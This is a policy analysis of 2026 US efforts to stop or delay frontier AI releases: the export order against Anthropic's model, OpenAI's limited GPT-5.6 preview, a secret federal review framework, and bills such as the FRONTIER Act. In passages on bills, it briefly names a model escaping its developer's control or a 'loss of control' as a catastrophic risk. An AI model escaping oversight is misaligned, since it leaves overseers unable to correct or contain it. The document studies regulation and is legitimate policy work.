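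### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited two powers in the letter. One covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

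The main legal dispute is over whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

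Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign companies could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Giving them access would then be a little like giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument works. Under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the version a computer runs) is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

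The order's breadth is also a problem, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. Even an engineer in Canada needed a licence. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, pointed out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. This is a decent argument for controlling the model's weights, but a weaker one for cutting off everyone who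 sends a prompt from abroad.

No court appears to have settled the question. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with nothing to decide. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

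### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and officials asked it to start with partners whose names it had shared with them. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day.

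About 20 partners had access while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluated the models. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). The administration then approved a broad release, which began on July 9. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched on June 26, the request delayed the public release by 13 days.

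No known rule required OpenAI to wait, so the request was not a gate under the one-question test. But OpenAI decided while Fable 5 was in its third week offline, with no date set for its return. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every later model.

A rough calculation shows why a company might agree. Suppose it expects to lose two weeks of general sales from a limited release, and thinks that refusing carries a one-in-four chance of an export ban. Refusing is the worse choice if the ban would last more than eight weeks, because a quarter of eight weeks is two weeks. The ban on Fable 5 turned out to be much shorter, but OpenAI could not have known this on June 26. A ban would also interrupt service for customers already using the model and damage the company's relations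 with officials.

There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with an export order. The company may also have wanted a second opinion on models it described as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and objected to making it the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

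### The secret framework

On August 3 an official confirmed, without giving details, that the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House held a meeting about it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft in July and sent edits.

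Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During a 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments that log every user. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, though a review that starts so late is more likely to delay the launch.

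Employees would have limited access to a model during the review, but it is unclear whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, the framework would also restrict internal use, at least for companies that took part.

The government has classified the benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, and it shares them with developers and researchers only as it sees fit. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The list of trusted partners is also secret, so outsiders do not know whether it includes any foreign government.

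The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The exemption is odd because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators, including Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, asked the administration in a letter for information about the framework, as Fortune (2026) and the Center for American Progress reported. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

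The text was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the text by early December.

Developers have kept releasing models. On September 1 Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The government has not published a framework or a list of reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether its process changed the date of this or any other launch since August.

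### No sign that state or EU disclosures played a part

California's SB 53 was in force in June, so Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the day it released Fable 5. But there is no evidence that this report, or any filing with a state or the EU, led to the export order. Anthropic's timeline begins with the Amazon report and includes no such filing. OpenAI showed its models to federal officials directly.

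Officials might have learned something useful about the models from a state or EU filing, but the filing could not have included the Amazon finding if the researchers made it after the launch. The federal government also had better information than it would have received under the state laws. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and CAISI could run OpenAI's models itself.

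Federal officials have meanwhile made less of their own information public. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026).

### The case for and against this kind of control

Speed is the best argument for what the government did. If a model could help strangers break into banks or power grids, a government would want to be able to stop it the same day. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and the model was offline within hours. By contrast, California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission was still gathering facts in December.

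Direct orders and requests are also flexible. Commerce could exempt a group of cyber defenders after two weeks while keeping the wider ban, and officials could raise new concerns with OpenAI as they tested its models. Lawmakers did not first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress strongly opposes the arrangement but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

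But the government had this flexibility because it had not published a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it followed neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same rule to every developer. The letter Anthropic received did not describe the security concern in any detail, so it was hard for the company to fix the problem or contest the decision.

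Secret rules make it hard for the public to detect unequal treatment. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened.

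Smaller companies complain that the large labs know the rules and helped edit them, while companies outside the meetings have to guess whether the rules will cover their next model. A company that guesses wrong may plan a launch that officials then ask it to postpone.

These decisions are hard to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, though a company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. A request is even harder to challenge, because the company has formally agreed to it. A restriction that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a judge rules, and a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue. In June, a customer went to court, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

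Lawfare described how the order also led users around the world to lose trust, and noted that a Japanese lab promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Palantir, an American defence contractor, suggested that customers use open-weight models to stay in control. Customers who do so will be using models that the August framework exempts and that an export order cannot switch off.

These objections are much stronger against a permanent system than against a single emergency order. A government facing an urgent threat may have to act before it can explain itself fully, but it could give its reasons within days and let a court review them. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute grants it and requires a transparent process based on technical facts. Members of Congress have introduced bills to replace these improvised controls.

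## Bills and proposals that would add a power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress in 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that threatened an imminent catastrophe. Developers could still release models without prior approval. Anthropic has proposed letting an agency bar a company's next release until the company corrects its safety reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

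### The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she supported it because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders.

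The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also carry the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report by release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, regular summaries of internal risk, registration |
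| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | A licensed outside verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The middle tier would cover a well-funded lab with few customers, which is exempt from the heavier duties in the state laws because its revenue is below $500 million a year.

The transparency report works as it does in California, and registration works much as it does in New York, so neither requires a developer to wait for approval.

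The federal duties are tougher in other ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would receive the full text of any report that a company redacts for the public. A breach could cost $1 million for each day it continued, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but whether it meets California's narrower definition is debatable.

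### The outside verifier

A very large developer must hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The verifier judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, for internal use as well as release, whereas the Illinois auditor checks only compliance. The verifier sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings first.

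The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 10 deaths on average, and its help with medical research will probably save 1,000 lives. The model passes easily if the verifier simply compares 10 deaths with 1,000 lives saved. Many people would still object to a company taking that chance on their behalf, and two honest verifiers could reach very different estimates of either number.

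If the verifier recommends fixes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is enough. The bill penalizes a company that refuses access or fails to file these documents, but it doesn't clearly penalize one that files on time without fixing anything. The Under Secretary's regulations must, however, address when corrective action is mandatory.

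The verifier cannot block a release. If it decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a referral. It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and defines "imminent" as "present or impending".

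A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If a company contests an order and both sides use all the time they have, the process runs like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
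| 0 | Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the matter |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one lapses |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The Secretary has to show adequate evidence at the hearing but may choose the official who conducts it. Until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional claims, so a company could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. Once the order is final, the federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that favors the government. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill does not limit the number of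 renewals.

An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would make it harder for a company to escape an order by switching models, as Harshvardhan Pandit thought companies could do under the EU's powers.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer would also face an injunction, and anyone who willfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

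### Why an emergency stop is different from approval

If the Secretary does nothing, the developer may train, use and release its model. The government must justify intervening, as the European Commission must when it restricts a model, but here it must also show that the danger is imminent. A model could fail the verifier's test without posing an imminent danger. For example, its safeguards might be too weak to prevent a biological attack that nobody is yet preparing. The Secretary could argue that the risk was already "present", but the company would have a reasonable counterargument.

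The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use, so an order under it could come before a model is released. Lawyers dispute whether the European Commission can act against an unreleased model.

Suppose a verifier examines an internal model on Monday and finds that it gives detailed help with a pathogen, beyond what the public can find elsewhere. The verifier refers the case on Thursday, and Commerce issues an order on Friday. The order would stop a launch planned for the following week, but the company could lawfully launch on Wednesday, because no clause makes it wait for the verifier or for Commerce. Friday's order would achieve very little if the company had published the model's weights that Wednesday.

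### What would happen to the state laws

The bill combines these new federal powers with preemption of state law. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The clause also covers requirements to obtain certification or "other approval" before release, so California could not replace its disclosure law with an approval law.

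The bill takes more power from the states than it gives to federal officials. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects developers of AI models of any size. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If companies learned to train a dangerous model with half the computing, no federal duty would apply to that model, and no state could cover it with its own disclosure law, unless Congress passed another bill.

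Laws that apply to businesses generally would survive, along with laws protecting children and rules on what state governments buy. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it would probably survive too, except for any claim that depends on a breach of SB 53. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal duties.

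The usual case for preemption is that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. That weakens the case for now, because the three laws are nearly identical. It would strengthen if states added conflicting audits or approval requirements. Preemption seems a reasonable trade if Commerce makes good use of its power to stop a model, but a bad one if Commerce neglects that power, because states would have lost their own means of responding.

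### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws because it thought the risks were too uncertain in 2025 for anything stricter. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here", as he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety tests.

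The policy framework that Anthropic published with his essay covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. An agency could act in four situations:

- the company has not completed or published a required report or evaluation
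- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents this as one possible approach and suggests lawmakers might start with something lighter.

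Anthropic's framework turns a disclosure duty into a condition of release more directly than any other proposal. For example, a company might publish its risk report in January, and the evaluator might write that it had only two days and never saw the model without safeguards. Under SB 53, the company could describe this limited review accurately and still release its next model in March. Anthropic's framework would let the agency prohibit that release until the evaluator had done the work properly, without having to show that either model was dangerous.

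The agency would have to impose the prohibition, so a company could release the March model if the agency did nothing. The violation would determine how hard the prohibition is to lift. A company that had forgotten to publish a system card could publish it the same day, but one whose evaluator had found a significant risk would need better safeguards and a new assessment, which might take months.

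The framework does not give the agency power to stop a training run. Whether the agency could restrict internal use is unclear. Risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, but the remedies refer only to "deployment". Companies could challenge any remedy through expedited court review, and the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

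### The October draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but the power to stop a model was much narrower in the draft than in those proposals.

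The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A missing report or a poor evaluation would no longer be enough to block a model.

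The draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, although much of the mockery was about its threshold, because a model expected to kill 49 people would fall below it. The main difference is that the draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington first, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce issue an order and defend it afterwards. If the judge took 30 days, people could keep using the model in the meantime unless the court stepped in sooner.

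Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

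The draft also weakened the evaluators. Like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they would report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but they would certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least be able to change over time.

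The draft's preemption clause, which caused the most trouble, would override roughly the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He seems to be right about California, where the attorney general can at least ask a court for an injunction under the state's general business law. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the June framework, which opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals.

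Hashim credits the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Requiring a judge's agreement also protects companies from hostile officials, whom Anthropic had good reason to fear after June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this fear had shaped the whole bill, and that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

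Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the bill's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Amodei's plan for a wait before AI builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers in September to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He opposes a general pause, but his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under it, the government could block risky training, and developers could not use a much stronger new model to help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

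Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

A legal wait of this kind would be a gate on one form of internal use, and it would apply even if the company never released the model. The delay it causes would be shorter than the wait, because researchers would keep working with the older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast and the wait lasts *W* days, the next model slips by:

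**delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)**

The formula holds as long as the work would take longer than the wait.

| Wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The rule would therefore slow development most when AI was speeding it up most, the situation that worries Amodei. It would do little if each new model were only slightly better at research than the last. Congress would also have to define "much stronger" and decide who judges whether a model meets the definition. If developers judged their own models, they could describe a large improvement as a small one.

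David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had already argued in September that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

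Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a court awards damages after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay. Lawmakers can combine liability with a power to stop a model. The EU will apply strict product liability rules from December 9, 2026, alongside the Commission's power to restrict models.

### Other proposals in Washington

OpenAI published a federal framework in June, eight days before Anthropic published its own. In a provision-by-provision review, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified the main difference as the inability of OpenAI's evaluator to block deployment. That evaluator could still embarrass a company or alert officials, but someone else would need the authority to act on the warning.

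Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model has to reach. Developers would need the department's cooperation to deploy if taking part means waiting for it to finish its tests, but not if they only have to hand over the model. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

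Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). TechSpot reports that developers who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison. The ban would cover training and internal use, and no safety report would exempt a system from it. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

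John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led Senate talks on federal legislation. They do not appear to have published a text by early December, so it is unclear whether their bill would include a power to stop a model. President Trump has promoted a voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which TechSpot describes as relying largely on companies to police themselves.

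Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Parekh notes that Democrats will then control both houses, which may help the stricter proposals and those that let states go further than federal law. The president could still veto any bill that passes.

### What each proposal would add

The table compares the proposals with the six conditions for turning a disclosure duty into a power to delay or refuse a model.

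| Proposal | Conditions it would supply | What is still missing for a gate on release | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rules on contents, a reviewer, a standard, and a bar once Commerce issues an order | A filing before release and a wait | Both |
| Anthropic's June framework | Rules on contents, a reviewer, a standard, and a bar once the agency or a court acts | A wait before the agency acts | Internal use unclear; not training |
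| Anthropic's October draft | A reviewer, a standard, and a bar once a court agrees | A wait while the court decides | Both, by court order |
| Amodei's November plan | Assessments, reviewers, and a wait before a model helps to build the next | A wait before public release | Both |
| OpenAI's June proposal | A reviewer | A bar on release | No power to block either |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A government reviewer, and a bar for developers that refuse to take part | A standard, and a clear rule on waiting | Neither; the bar covers deployment |
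| Sanders and Casar | A standard and a permanent bar | Any way to obtain permission | Both |

None of these bills and proposals clearly requires a developer to file a report and then wait before an ordinary public release. Amodei's plan has the clearest fixed waiting period, but that period applies to building the next model.

### The main objections

Sacks objects that leading companies will capture regulation by writing rules that keep out their competitors. Noah (2026) raises a similar worry from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, arguing that Trump is wrong to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. The FRONTIER Act would do little to exclude newcomers, because only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development need a verifier, and start-ups below the computing threshold have no duties. The October draft is better evidence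 for the objection, because it risked giving a leading company weak rules and banning states from passing stronger ones.

Political misuse is a more serious danger. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for its safety refusals (Daily Journal, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary suspend a company's best model for up to 45 days with almost no court review. If the suspension cost the company $5 million in profit a day, it would lose $225 million over the full 45 days, even if the secretary later withdrew the order.

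But the government can already do something similar with fewer safeguards, as it showed in June with an export order that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to give its reasons for an order, tell the company how to get it lifted and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still issue another order like the one in June by saying they were acting against foreign espionage instead. Letting a court review provisional orders within a few days would be a sensible improvement.

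Evaluators are scarce. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people who understand frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers don't need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client, so the duty might start late or never. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order on other evidence, but would be less likely to learn of a danger in time. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, and would eventually like a government agency to be able to do the work. A verifier has reason to be strict because it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

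Opponents also worry that American rules will help foreign competitors. Parekh describes Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as being on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. The FRONTIER Act would cover a foreign company that sold its model in the United States, but an order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The worry about competitors is a stronger objection to a wait that applies to every major model than to an emergency power that the government might use once in several years. If a US developer had a six-month lead and each new model slipped by 30 days, it would lose that lead after six models, unless its competitors also waited or relied on copying its work.
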